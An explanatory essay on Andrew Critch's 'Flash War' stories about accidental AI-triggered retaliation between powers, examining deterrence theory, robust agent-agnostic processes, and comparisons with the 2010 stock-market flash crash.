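# Andrew Critch's "Flash War" stories: automated retaliation between AI-equipped powers

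## The two stories and what they assume

"Flash War" is the title of two very short stories about an accidental war between countries that use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch each other's weapons. In both, one country's detection system malfunctions and reports an attack that is not happening, the country retaliates, and everyone on Earth dies. Machines carry out the retaliation in one story and people do in the other. More broadly, a flash war is a conflict that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. The name recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

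Andrew Critch, who wrote the stories, is a mathematician by training. He worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and later joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He published both stories on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a long post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote it for researchers and institutions that think about existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that AI ends humanity), especially AI researchers.

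All the stories in the post are "multipolar", meaning that the world has several AI-enabled powers and none of them dominates. Humanity dies out in each, and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Critch sorted the stories by speed. The slow ones are about the "Production Web", an economy of automated companies that gradually uses up the farmland, water and air that people need. The fast ones are Flash War and a much quicker Production Web. He asked readers to focus on what he called robust agent-agnostic processes rather than on speed. These processes tend to produce the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps.

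### Why a country might automate its retaliation

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with unacceptable harm. But once the missiles have landed, firing back saves nobody, so an enemy may expect the victim not to retaliate. A country that wants its enemies to believe the threat therefore has a reason to give up the choice of whether to retaliate in advance. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared deterrence to burning the bridges behind you as you face the enemy.

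Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, once told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent in tanks, "Our rockets will fly automatically". By Harriman's account, Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. The exchange appears in *Nations have been known to bluff*, a blog's extract from a later book by Schelling. Khrushchev may well have been bluffing, but he evidently thought that calling the response automatic made the threat more convincing.

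Schelling's most direct remark on automation is in a footnote to a thought experiment about a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and with a known probability the box sets off total war. Its owner tells the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet his demands, and that he has no way to stop it. Schelling adds in the footnote that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the enemy has to prolong the danger by holding out in the hope that the owner will lose his nerve. But the box is meant to compel the enemy to do something, such as leave a country, whereas ordinary deterrence is only meant to keep the enemy from acting. The risk from the box also begins as soon as the owner starts it.

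James Johnson, who lectures in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, applied the argument to retaliation in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023). He used the footnote to set out the case for letting a machine launch. A device that responds to provocation no matter what does not depend on a leader's resolve, so the enemy cannot test whether a leader will back down.

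That much transfers well, but the chapter's point about oversized threats does not. Schelling held that in ordinary deterrence too large a threat is "superfluous but not self-defeating", because nothing happens unless the enemy misbehaves. If a detector can raise a false alarm, the machine may fire even when the enemy has behaved perfectly. A country with automatic retaliation and an imperfect detector has something close to the black box, except that nobody knows the odds and no concession will turn it off.

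Johnson himself argued against automation. Hacking, poisoned data or a faked signal could make such a system fire or fail, and he reported a consensus among nuclear-armed powers that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit of automatic launch. That consensus is hard to reconcile with Perimetr, a Soviet-era system for automated nuclear retaliation that Western writers call the "Dead Hand". Some media reports claim that Perimetr now uses AI.

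### What happens in v.1a and v.1b

Critch put both stories under the heading "Flash War, v.1" and labelled them v.1a and v.1b. The post contains no v.2. The stories share a three-sentence set-up, and each adds two sentences of its own.

In the set-up, Country A and Country B both develop AI technology for monitoring the arsenals of foreign powers. These arsenals might be nuclear weapons or fleets of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's order. Each country hopes its monitoring will deter the other from attacking.

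In v.1a, which Critch subtitled "humans out of the loop", each country configures its detection system to answer a perceived attack automatically with "all-out annihilation of the enemy and their allies". Country A's system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone. Critch doesn't describe the steps in between, but they are easy to infer. A's system falsely reports an attack, and A's weapons launch. B's system then correctly reports an attack, and B's weapons launch. One malfunction is enough to destroy both countries because B's system works as designed.

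In v.1b, "humans in the loop", a person has to act before the system's output leads to the use of force. Each country appoints one or more people to monitor the output and publicly instructs them to answer a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy. (The instruction no longer mentions allies, perhaps by accident.) It is public because a secret instruction would deter nobody. One day A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information. The team follows its instructions, and the same war results.

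In Critch's stories, the world goes from peace to all-out retaliation in one step, without a hacker breaking into either system, an existing crisis between the countries, or a border clash that escalates. The machines have no hidden goals. Apart from the monitoring, a Cold War computer with one simple rule could do what the AI does in v.1a.

### Five premises

With so little plot, the assumptions are easy to list:

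- A detection system raises a false alarm.
- A perceived attack is enough to trigger the response.
- The response is total.
- Nobody stops it.
- Everyone dies.

Of the stories' assumptions, the false alarm is the easiest to accept. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports in *What would the world look like after a nuclear war* that the world has come close to unintended nuclear war many times. Schelling thought the danger was greatest in a crisis, when forces are on high alert and each side has reason to react quickly. By that reasoning, Critch's malfunction comes at a comparatively safe time, because no crisis precedes it. Schelling also doubted that the risk of false alarms could be reduced below a certain level without creating worse risks. For example, a detector that is very slow to report an attack may miss a real one.

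The step from alarm to launch is harder to accept, at least in v.1a, where the system is designed to launch automatically after an alarm. The consensus that Johnson describes is a reason to doubt that a nuclear power would choose that design. v.1b assumes much less, only that a government orders its officers to retaliate on warning and that the officers believe their screens. They may not believe them, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false. v.1b is still the more realistic story for nuclear weapons, but v.1a may be more realistic for fleets of autonomous weapons, because the consensus covers only nuclear launch.

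Countries A and B could have chosen a policy other than total retaliation. Much of Schelling's chapter is about the options between doing nothing and destroying everything, such as a limited war, or reprisals against one city at a time until the other side withdraws. He saw a practical advantage in threatening less than certain annihilation. If a country threatens certain all-out war and has misjudged its enemy, it must either fight that war or let its threat lose all credibility. If it had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, it would avoid the war nineteen times out of twenty. This reasoning applies to Countries A and B because a country that mistakes a false alarm for an attack has misjudged its enemy almost completely. Schelling did not think the milder policies were safe, however, because a limited nuclear strike invites some reply, and the exchange "may taper off, or it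 may explode".

Many readers will expect someone to step in. RAND, an American policy research institute, reported in November 2025 that its researchers thought AI unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements restrain them further. This is a fair objection to v.1b but a weaker one to v.1a, where leaders have no crisis to manage until the weapons are already in the air. RAND's researchers count deterrence as a safeguard, while Critch makes it the cause of the disaster. Both could be right, since the same threat might prevent some deliberate wars and turn one accident into a catastrophe.

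Critch stipulates the deaths in his stories. In *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) estimate that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 6 billion people. In their scenario, burning cities send 150 million metric tons of black smoke into the stratosphere, which dims the sun for years and causes harvests to collapse. They assume that international food trade stops, that people waste no food, and that much of the grain now grown for livestock goes to people. They also assume that each country feeds as many of its people as it can at the minimum needed for normal physical activity, and they count everyone else as starving.

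The world has a little over 8 billion people, so even by this calculation some 2 billion would survive the famine. Robock and colleagues think such models probably understate the harm, because they leave out radioactive fallout, extra ultraviolet radiation and the loss of fertiliser, transport and social order. Other modellers expect far less soot. The review *Extinction of the human species* describes that disagreement and judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

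On present evidence, "kills everyone" overstates what a nuclear flash war would do. A war between smaller powers would be even further from killing everyone. Robock and colleagues estimate that 1 to 2 billion people would be at risk of famine in their smaller scenarios. The countries in Critch's stories may instead have fleets of autonomous weapons, and calculations about smoke are little help in estimating what those would do. Critch's intended readers care a great deal about the gap between 6 billion deaths and extinction, but the route from malfunction to war is the same in either case.

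### Fast wars and slow wars

Critch told fast stories partly for completeness and partly because he thought very rapid technological change could catch humanity off guard. His main reason was that fast stories contain the highest proportion of automated decisions, which gives a computer scientist more opportunity to specify in technical terms exactly what is happening. He suggested that, for some AI researchers, the easiest way to prevent the slow disasters might be to study the fast ones first and then see what changes when people carry out some of the steps more slowly.

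v.1a and v.1b are a small version of that exercise. Take out the software that launches the weapons, put in a team of people, and compare the endings. The endings match, but only because Critch wrote them that way. The team in v.1b could have waited, or telephoned Country B, and he has them obey. The pair is a clear illustration of the claim that swapping machines for people need not change the outcome. It is not evidence for how often the claim holds.

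Critch noted that a slow war gives people more chances to propose peace, so extinction might be more probable in a flash war. But a slow war could also cause extinction. In his example, the two sides of a world war reluctantly keep building more lethal robots to target each other's citizens and leaders, and casualties mount until no one is left. This can happen without any detector failing. Both sides have plenty of time to stop, but Critch doesn't explain why neither does.

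### The 2025 story

Critch offered a reason four years later, in a story he wrote with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI might lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. One of its stories is about states. Critch and Tsimerman class it as intentional, even though nobody in it sets out to destroy humanity, because they treat an intent to kill some people as covering everyone else who dies as a result.

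The story begins well before any shooting. Robots and cheap solar power make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and come to regard one another as expendable. Diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, and countries prepare more for war. Armies replace soldiers with drones, which governments promote as a way to save lives and money. Human operators command the drones remotely at first, but they hand over almost all control to the AI as it improves. Eventually, fleets of tens of millions of drones move in synchrony.

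Governments can now program "red lines" directly into the fleets, so that a fleet attacks if a rival crosses a set boundary. Leaders who want to look tough in a negotiation sometimes tighten the rules. The rules start out narrow, but the counterattacks they prescribe are excessive. A drone fleet answers one violation with a strike that crosses a deeper boundary on the other side, whose fleet then strikes back. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult, and they fear that their citizens will think them weak. More automated conflicts break out. The machines can keep fighting even as the people they defend die out, and the eventual global war kills almost all humans.

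This version doesn't need two of the more doubtful premises of the 2021 version, a policy of total retaliation and a malfunction. A series of limited responses, each somewhat too strong, adds up to total retaliation. The drones follow their governments' instructions, and the fault lies in how one country's rules interact with another's. Schelling had pictured limited war as a graduated series of trip wires, each with only some chance of setting off general war, so that an enemy who touched one could still withdraw. Critch and Tsimerman keep the series, but in their version each wire is certain to go off.

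The fear of looking weak gives people in the story a motive to let the disaster continue even when they can see it coming, which v.1a and v.1b both lack. The strength of that motive is open to dispute. Johnson raised the possibility that when the danger comes from a mechanism outside the leaders' control, a crisis may become less of a test of wills, and stepping back may do less damage to their reputations. A president could blame the machine. That excuse is more plausible after a malfunction, as in Flash War, than in the 2025 story, where some leaders tightened the red lines themselves as a show of strength.

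## What a robust agent-agnostic process is, and whether deterrence is one

Critch wrote v.1a and v.1b to illustrate the robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. An agent here can be a person, a company, a country or a machine. His everyday example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a group of people walking to a restaurant.

"Robust" means the process recovers from disturbances. If a shop window distracts one person in a group walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. "Agent-agnostic" means it doesn't matter who does which job. The people in front choose the route and the people behind follow, but the walkers can swap places several times and still arrive at the same restaurant.

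A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. When children pass a whispered message down a line, the process is agent-agnostic because any child can stand anywhere, but it isn't robust because a single mishearing spoils the message and nothing repairs it. A guided walk is robust if the guide rounds up stragglers, but it isn't agent-agnostic because it depends on the guide.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, explained agent-agnosticism a little differently. In a comment under the username tkgilbert, he wrote that the term is for settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. To understand why a market failed, you would ask about monopolies, unions and regulation before asking what one firm did. Gilbert was writing about markets, and he expected multipolar disasters to come mostly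 from market failures that call for stronger antitrust enforcement. His idea would need some adapting to apply to two hostile countries.

Critch noted that if you want to keep one person from going to the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the plan than to pull that person away. He suspected that some dangers from AI are similar. Shutting down one AI system or company, or making it behave better, might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing how society is organised.

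### What keeps a process on course

Critch argued that a robust process probably has a control loop, which is feedback that brings the process back on course after a disturbance. In the Production Web, his story about automated companies, the control loop is competition, because companies that automate less fall behind. He told versions in which managers lose their jobs first, engineers lose theirs first, or banks automate to keep up, and they all end the same way.

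Critch gave a shorter example about AI companies that race to the bottom on safety. Any company that tries to keep its standards falls behind, and the others keep racing. He wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust" for processes like these. It probably would, since "robust" ordinarily means hard to disturb in the first place, and the walkers are easy to disturb.

Critch advised against treating RAAPs as agents. They reminded some of his peers of "Meditations on Moloch", an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates, and answers with the name of an ancient god. Critch did sketch a way to treat them as agents, in which an agent could be a RAAP that runs on other agents, cuts across the boundaries between them, and tends to keep functioning if you interfere with one of them. But he thought this would confuse people more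 than it helped. He wanted readers to look for control loops that are not inside any of the usual characters in stories about the future.

If no character is in charge, there is nobody to persuade or punish, so the only option left is to change the rules. Critch therefore called avoiding harmful RAAPs a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. A standard example is the auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders then gain nothing by understating what the item is worth to them, so the seller gets honest bids even from self-interested bidders.

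Good rules can also produce beneficial RAAPs. Critch's examples include high-reliability organisations, which operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their safety routines keep working as staff come and go. A process of that kind would be useful in a missile-warning centre.

### Does deterrence qualify?

Critch wrote that v.1a and v.1b share a RAAP, "the deterrence of major threats with major threats". The stories fit the agent-agnostic half of the definition, because they end the same way whether machines or people retaliate. Swapping the countries wouldn't change the ending either, since a malfunction in B's system would do as much damage as one in A's.

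As written, the stories show a process that is agent-agnostic but fragile. Critch spelled out a control loop for economic competition but not for deterrence, and it isn't obvious what the loop would be. If the team in v.1b gets the false alarm and refuses to fire, nothing steers the two countries back towards war that afternoon, and the war fails to happen much as the whispered message fails to arrive.

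A control loop might still keep the threats in place. Suppose Country A's government tells its team to wait for confirmation before firing. Country B still threatens annihilation, A's generals complain that their own threat has lost its force, and a later government restores the old instruction. That would be a control loop in Critch's sense, though it would take years to act and would restore the readiness to retaliate without itself starting a war. On this reading, deterrence robustly tends toward two countries standing ready to destroy each other, and war comes when a malfunction triggers the retaliation.

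This reconstruction goes beyond Critch's post, and Cold War history fits it only loosely. The United States and Russia have cut their nuclear arsenals greatly since the 1980s, which a strong control loop should have prevented. But they made many of the cuts through treaties that bound both sides, and neither country gave up its threat to retaliate. This roughly matches the restaurant example, in which the whole group could change its plan more easily than one member could.

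Deterrence is also harder to reform than economic competition. In Critch's economic story, the better the control loop works, the closer humanity gets to disaster. Deterrence, however, can prevent deliberate attacks, so a government that weakened the loop to avoid an accidental war might get a deliberate one instead. The mechanism-design problem is to find rules under which countries still retaliate against real attacks but rarely respond to false alarms.

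### Accident or structure?

Both wars can reasonably be called accidents, since a detector broke, and Critch agreed that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But he called the practice of deterring threats with threats an essential cause too, and he seems right. A false alarm in Country A kills everyone because of how both countries have promised to respond. Removing either the malfunction or the promises would prevent the war, so work on either one helps. Critch concluded that the same event can be both a harmful accident and the result of a harmful RAAP.

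Critch suggested that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, might call the background condition a "structural risk". A structural risk comes from the relationship between actors, such as distrust, more than from any one actor's error or malice. Countries A and B distrust each other deeply and have no way to de-escalate. If they had a telephone line that both sides trusted, a call might keep the same malfunction from escalating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work is useful for showing that distrust is dangerous, but Critch thought it paid too little attention to control loops, which help explain why distrust persists.

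The concept of tightly coupled systems, also on Critch's list of related work, helps to explain how accident and structure reinforce each other. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularised it in *Normal Accidents*. The parts of such a system depend on each other so closely that a failure in one quickly spreads to the rest. Critch argued that building these systems is itself a RAAP, because tight couplings often create problems that people patch with more tight couplings. He did not apply this to Flash War, but it is easy to imagine how it would apply. Suppose Country A worries that its team will react too slowly, so it connects the detector directly to the weapons. Country B now has less time to respond to A, so it does the same. If governments do behave this way, v.1b is an early stage of v.1a rather than a lasting alternative to it.

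### An illustrative calculation

The calculation below illustrates how much depends on the people in the loop. Its numbers are invented and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose two countries each have an average of r false alarms per year, and each alarm leads to retaliation with probability q. Accidental launches then occur at an average rate of 2rq per year. If the alarms are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without a launch is e^(−2rqT), where e is about 2.718. Any launch starts the war, so the chance of war within T years is 1 − e^(−2rqT).

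Let r be 0.01, which is one false alarm per country per century on average, and let T be 50 years.

| How the countries respond to false alarms | Chance of war in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Both always retaliate (q = 1) | 63% |
| Both always retaliate, but alarms are half as frequent (r = 0.005) | 39% |
| Both retaliate 95% of the time (q = 0.95) | 61% |
| One always retaliates, the other 10% of the time | 42% |
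| Both retaliate 10% of the time (q = 0.1) | 9.5% |

The formula depends on the rate of alarms and the probability of retaliation only through their product. Making retaliation half as likely therefore reduces the danger as much as building a detector that raises half as many alarms. This quantifies Critch's answer to the accident objection.

v.1a corresponds to q = 1, and so does v.1b, because Critch has the team obey. The outcome is indifferent to who decides only if people obey about as reliably as machines. Officers who fire 95% of the time are hardly safer than software, while officers who fire 10% of the time cut the risk from 63% to 9.5%. A believer in RAAPs could reply that this only buys time. With a constant rate above zero the chance of war still creeps towards certainty, and at q = 0.1 it reaches 63% after 500 years. But 450 extra years is a long time in which to change the policy.

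If only one country has cautious officers, the risk falls to 42%. Most of the risk remains because the other country's false alarms are as dangerous as before. This gives some support to Critch's view that fixing one agent is not enough. The risk is higher with more countries. If five countries always retaliate and any launch starts a general war, the chance of war over 50 years is 92%.

In practice, r and q would vary. A crisis could raise both, since forces on high alert produce more alarms and nervous officers are more likely to believe them. In quieter times, engineers repair the faults that caused earlier alarms, and officers who have seen several false ones may doubt the next. The formula also leaves out deliberate attacks, which might become more likely if an enemy thought the officers would hesitate.

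A government has that last worry too, and its response could act as a control loop. If it finds that its officers hesitate, it can drill them harder, replace them or give their job to a machine, and each of these pushes q back towards 1. If most governments would do this, deterrence is much closer to being a RAAP, and v.1b ends like v.1a in the long run. If governments tolerate hesitation, or quietly welcome it, the two stories should end differently most of the time.

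### What readers made of the concept

Critch's post finished 20th of the 149 posts on the final list in LessWrong's review of 2021 posts, for which 238 people voted, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reprints a review by Adam Shimi, who had all the alignment researchers he mentored study the post. He considered it among the most important ever written on how AI might lead to doom, because it shows that disaster "doesn't require an agent to take over the whole world". He also said that Eric Drexler had the insight earlier, in work that Shimi found unreadable.

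He gave this praise even though the scenarios did not convince him. He thought Critch made the economy too efficient, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel against automation. A similar objection applies to war. A country whose weapons would survive a first strike can wait before responding, so it may feel little pressure to retaliate after a single alarm.

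Another reader replied to the review that the post was a distraction. This reader granted that the post is well written and that some important problems have nothing to do with agency, by which the reader meant roughly the danger from AI systems that pursue their own goals. But the reader thought that the biggest problems do involve agency, and that the post encourages people to work on the wrong ones. This is a disagreement about priorities, and someone could fully agree with the reader and still believe that Country A and Country B are in trouble. Flash War is also a poor example for the reader's side, because its machines have no goals of their own.

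The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato was more constructive. He liked the stories and expected to rethink many ideas in terms of RAAPs, but he wanted to see a post about a single RAAP that explained what causes it, what empirical evidence shows that it exists, and how it affects the various ways in which AI might go wrong. He also doubted that there is one true RAAP behind each story, and pictured a web of related pressures with several places to intervene.

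Uesato's request is especially apt for deterrence, where Critch offered a name for the process and two very short stories. Evidence would have to come from what governments have done, such as whether countries that lowered their alert levels later raised them, and how often they did so because of their rivals' behaviour. It would also help to know what happened to officers who ignored an alarm that proved false, and whether their superiors then changed the instructions, the staff or the machines.

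## How far the comparison with stock-market flash crashes holds

People who write about flash wars are usually thinking of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs at many firms reacted to one another. They worry that two countries' weapons could do the same.

### Where the term comes from

The term "flash war" appeared in print about six years before Critch's post, in Alexander Velez-Green's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Defense One, 2015). Velez-Green was then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. One of his examples was a textbook on flies that reached a price of $23.6 million on Amazon. One bookseller's program always charged 1.27059 times the rival's price, and the rival's program always charged 0.9983 times the first one's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, so a $100 book would pass $23 million after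 52 rounds without either program making an error.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the same think tank, titled Part IV of his book *Army of None* (2018) "Flash War" and included chapters on an arms race in speed and on autonomy in cyberspace. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article with a fictional flash war in which American and Chinese leaders themselves authorise a limited nuclear exchange, for reasons nobody fully understands. Neither side in the story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, so the term already covered wars with people in the loop, as in v.1b.

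Critch wrote about flash wars and flash economies in 2021 but did not discuss the 2010 flash crash, although he had been an algorithmic trader. In 2023, he and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed it in *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. *TASRA* uses the crash as an example of harm for which no one in particular is responsible. It adds that humans were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, which might not always be possible with more powerful AI.

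### What happened on 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report. The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies or insure against a fall in it. One contract was worth roughly $50,000.

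The day was already a bad one for markets because investors were nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier large sale.

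The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade extremely fast and avoid holding much at any one time. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2:41, aggressively sold about 2,000 of them. When too few long-term buyers appeared, the traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200.

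The fund's program counted all of this as volume. Each minute it would try to sell about 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, or about 900 if 10,000 had changed hands. The reselling therefore made the program sell faster, which gave the traders more to resell.

The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and standing offers to buy dropped below 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders can enter, change or cancel orders during such a pause, but no trade goes through until an auction sets a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon rose. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause with the recovery. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while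 prices were rising.

Individual shares had their own crisis from about 2:45, and people played a larger part in it. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), which draws on the SEC's interviews with these firms, reports that staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Many cut back their trading or stopped.

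With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. When Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% on the day, about $25 million in purchases would have stopped the fall, but buyers across the whole market didn't put up that much. The loss reached 36% before the shares rose more than 25% in five minutes.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the market value that briefly disappeared at $1 trillion. Most shares were back at sensible prices by 3:00, and after the close the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Critch and Russell are therefore only partly right that humans reversed the damage. Cancelling those trades was the only deliberate human repair, since the recovery in futures came after an automatic pause, when buyers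 returned for their own reasons.

### How far the algorithms were to blame

*Preventing a flash war*, an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says regulators found that high-frequency algorithms were the "primary drivers" of the crash. The regulators did not go that far. Berman, who was on the SEC's staff, rejected both the view that fast traders directly caused the crash and the view that they steady prices. He found that they took about as many offers out of the stock market as they put in, and that they "did ride that wave down".

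Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-Mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They picked out the 16 busiest accounts among traders who buy and sell all day without holding much. During the crash, these accounts' holdings moved with prices just as they had on the earlier days. The accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. That seems the fairest verdict, and it means that fast traders worsened Thursday's crash by behaving in a way that had done no visible harm the day before.

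Deliberate manipulation may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with placing large orders to sell E-Minis that he planned to cancel. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders. If the CFTC was right, he helped cause the crash by feeding false signals to other people's programs, which is one of the dangers Johnson saw in automated retaliation.

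### Which war stories resemble the crash

v.1a and v.1b are not much like a flash crash, because the first response leaves nothing to escalate. They are closer to the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The 2010 crash needed no broken part. The fund's program sold as instructed, the fast traders traded as usual, and the harm came from the combination.

The drone story that Critch wrote with Tsimerman in 2025 does have this feedback, since each fleet's counterattack provokes the other's. So does a scenario in the Defense One article, in which Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences reply. As the number of attacks grows, it crosses preset limits, which extends the retaliation to new networks.

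The booksellers' arithmetic shows when an exchange like this grows. Suppose each side's programmed reply is a fixed multiple of the strike it has received. If both sides use 1.1, the strikes are nearly seven times as strong after each side has replied ten times. If one side uses 0.8 and the other uses 1.1, they shrink to just over a quarter of their original strength. The exchange escalates only if the product of the two multiples is more than one, so one country can damp it by showing enough restraint. That isn't possible in v.1a because the first reply is total.

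Real attacks are not so easy to measure, and the first country to stop hacking back leaves itself exposed. Velez-Green called the two countries' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stop.

When shares become cheap, people buy them in the hope of profit, which helps to stop a crash. No similar motive leads anyone to intervene between two drone fleets. But in one respect the comparison makes war look harder to stop than it is, because inaction is more useful in a war. The traders who withdrew on 6 May deepened the fall by leaving fewer buyers to support prices, whereas an officer who declines to fire removes a necessary step in the escalation.

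The comparison also errs in the other direction, by making a flash war look easier to stop than it would be. Every E-Mini trade goes through a single exchange, whose rules bind all the traders and whose computers can stop them all at once. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that such fail-safes work where an overarching authority can enforce shared rules, and that international politics has no such authority. They also credited circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities with stopping the 2010 crash, but the pause that helped was the futures exchange's own. The market-wide breakers, the main safeguard, never triggered because they were set wrongly for that day, even though the market had strong regulators.

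The exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades because a trade is a record of who owes what to whom, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. Because trades can be reversed, regulators can also learn from failures. Altmann and Sauer reported that small crashes and interventions happen daily. New rules for single shares had triggered in about a dozen stocks within months, which gave Berman's colleagues a good idea of what to improve. Two hostile militaries cannot rehearse how their weapons will interact, and they may not survive the first serious failure.

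### How long the weapons take to arrive

The most obvious similarity between flash crashes and flash wars is supposed to be speed, but nuclear weapons are slow by the standards of stock trading. Altmann and Sauer give flight times of 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and several hours for bombers and cruise missiles. During Cold War false alarms, that time let people check again and find the mistake.

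The speed of a decision matters most when the attack itself is nearly instant, as in cyber conflict, short-range combat, and attacks with directed-energy weapons such as lasers. It matters less for a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. If a program decides to launch in one second and a team takes five minutes, the missile lands about 30 minutes after the alarm in the first case and 35 minutes after it in the second, which makes little difference to the people it hits.

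This objection counts more against the word "flash" than against v.1a. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled, so Country A's mistake is irreversible within seconds of the alarm. Country B then has up to half an hour to check its instruments, but they will only confirm that missiles are coming. Country A could use that time only to call B, explain the mistake, and ask B to accept the destruction of its cities without retaliating.

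The objection hardly applies to fleets of autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer imagined two drone swarms close together in a severe crisis. Each swarm's software must react to signs of attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may not survive. If the software mistook sunlight for a rocket flame, it could start the fighting. In 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said his country would delegate lethal authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the Pentagon to reconsider.

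A purely digital exchange would be very unlikely to kill everyone, but it might not stay digital. Countries rely on computer networks to warn them of nuclear attack and to pass on orders, and a fast cyber exchange could disable some of these networks on purpose or by accident. A country that lost them would have to guess whether its rival was blinding it before a first strike. Altmann and Sauer made a similar argument about drone swarms, which could attack the antennas, sensors and command systems that nuclear forces need. They thought the possibility alone would make nuclear powers more nervous, even if an attack was unlikely to succeed.

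The 2010 crash spread in a comparable way. Traders who make their living by keeping futures and shares in line with each other bought the falling E-Minis and immediately sold the matching shares, so a link that is useful on ordinary days carried the fall from one market to the other. In the military case, the fast part might be over in seconds, leaving people to face the slow weapons with damaged instruments and very little time. That would look more like v.1b than v.1a.

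### A circuit breaker for war

In finance, a circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. American exchanges introduced market-wide ones after the crash of 1987. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of breakers for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if a price moved 10% within five minutes. Firms already had private pauses, but a pause works best if everybody takes it together, and these began at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits, so that many people can't see the field.

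Scharre regretted in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack these fail-safes. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed, and admitted that there are no good answers. Velez-Green had suggested a "human circuit breaker", a person who can shut an operation down before it runs out of control. A country can adopt this safeguard without anyone else's agreement, but it stops only that country's weapons, and in Velez-Green's own cyber scenario a country that stops alone is left exposed.

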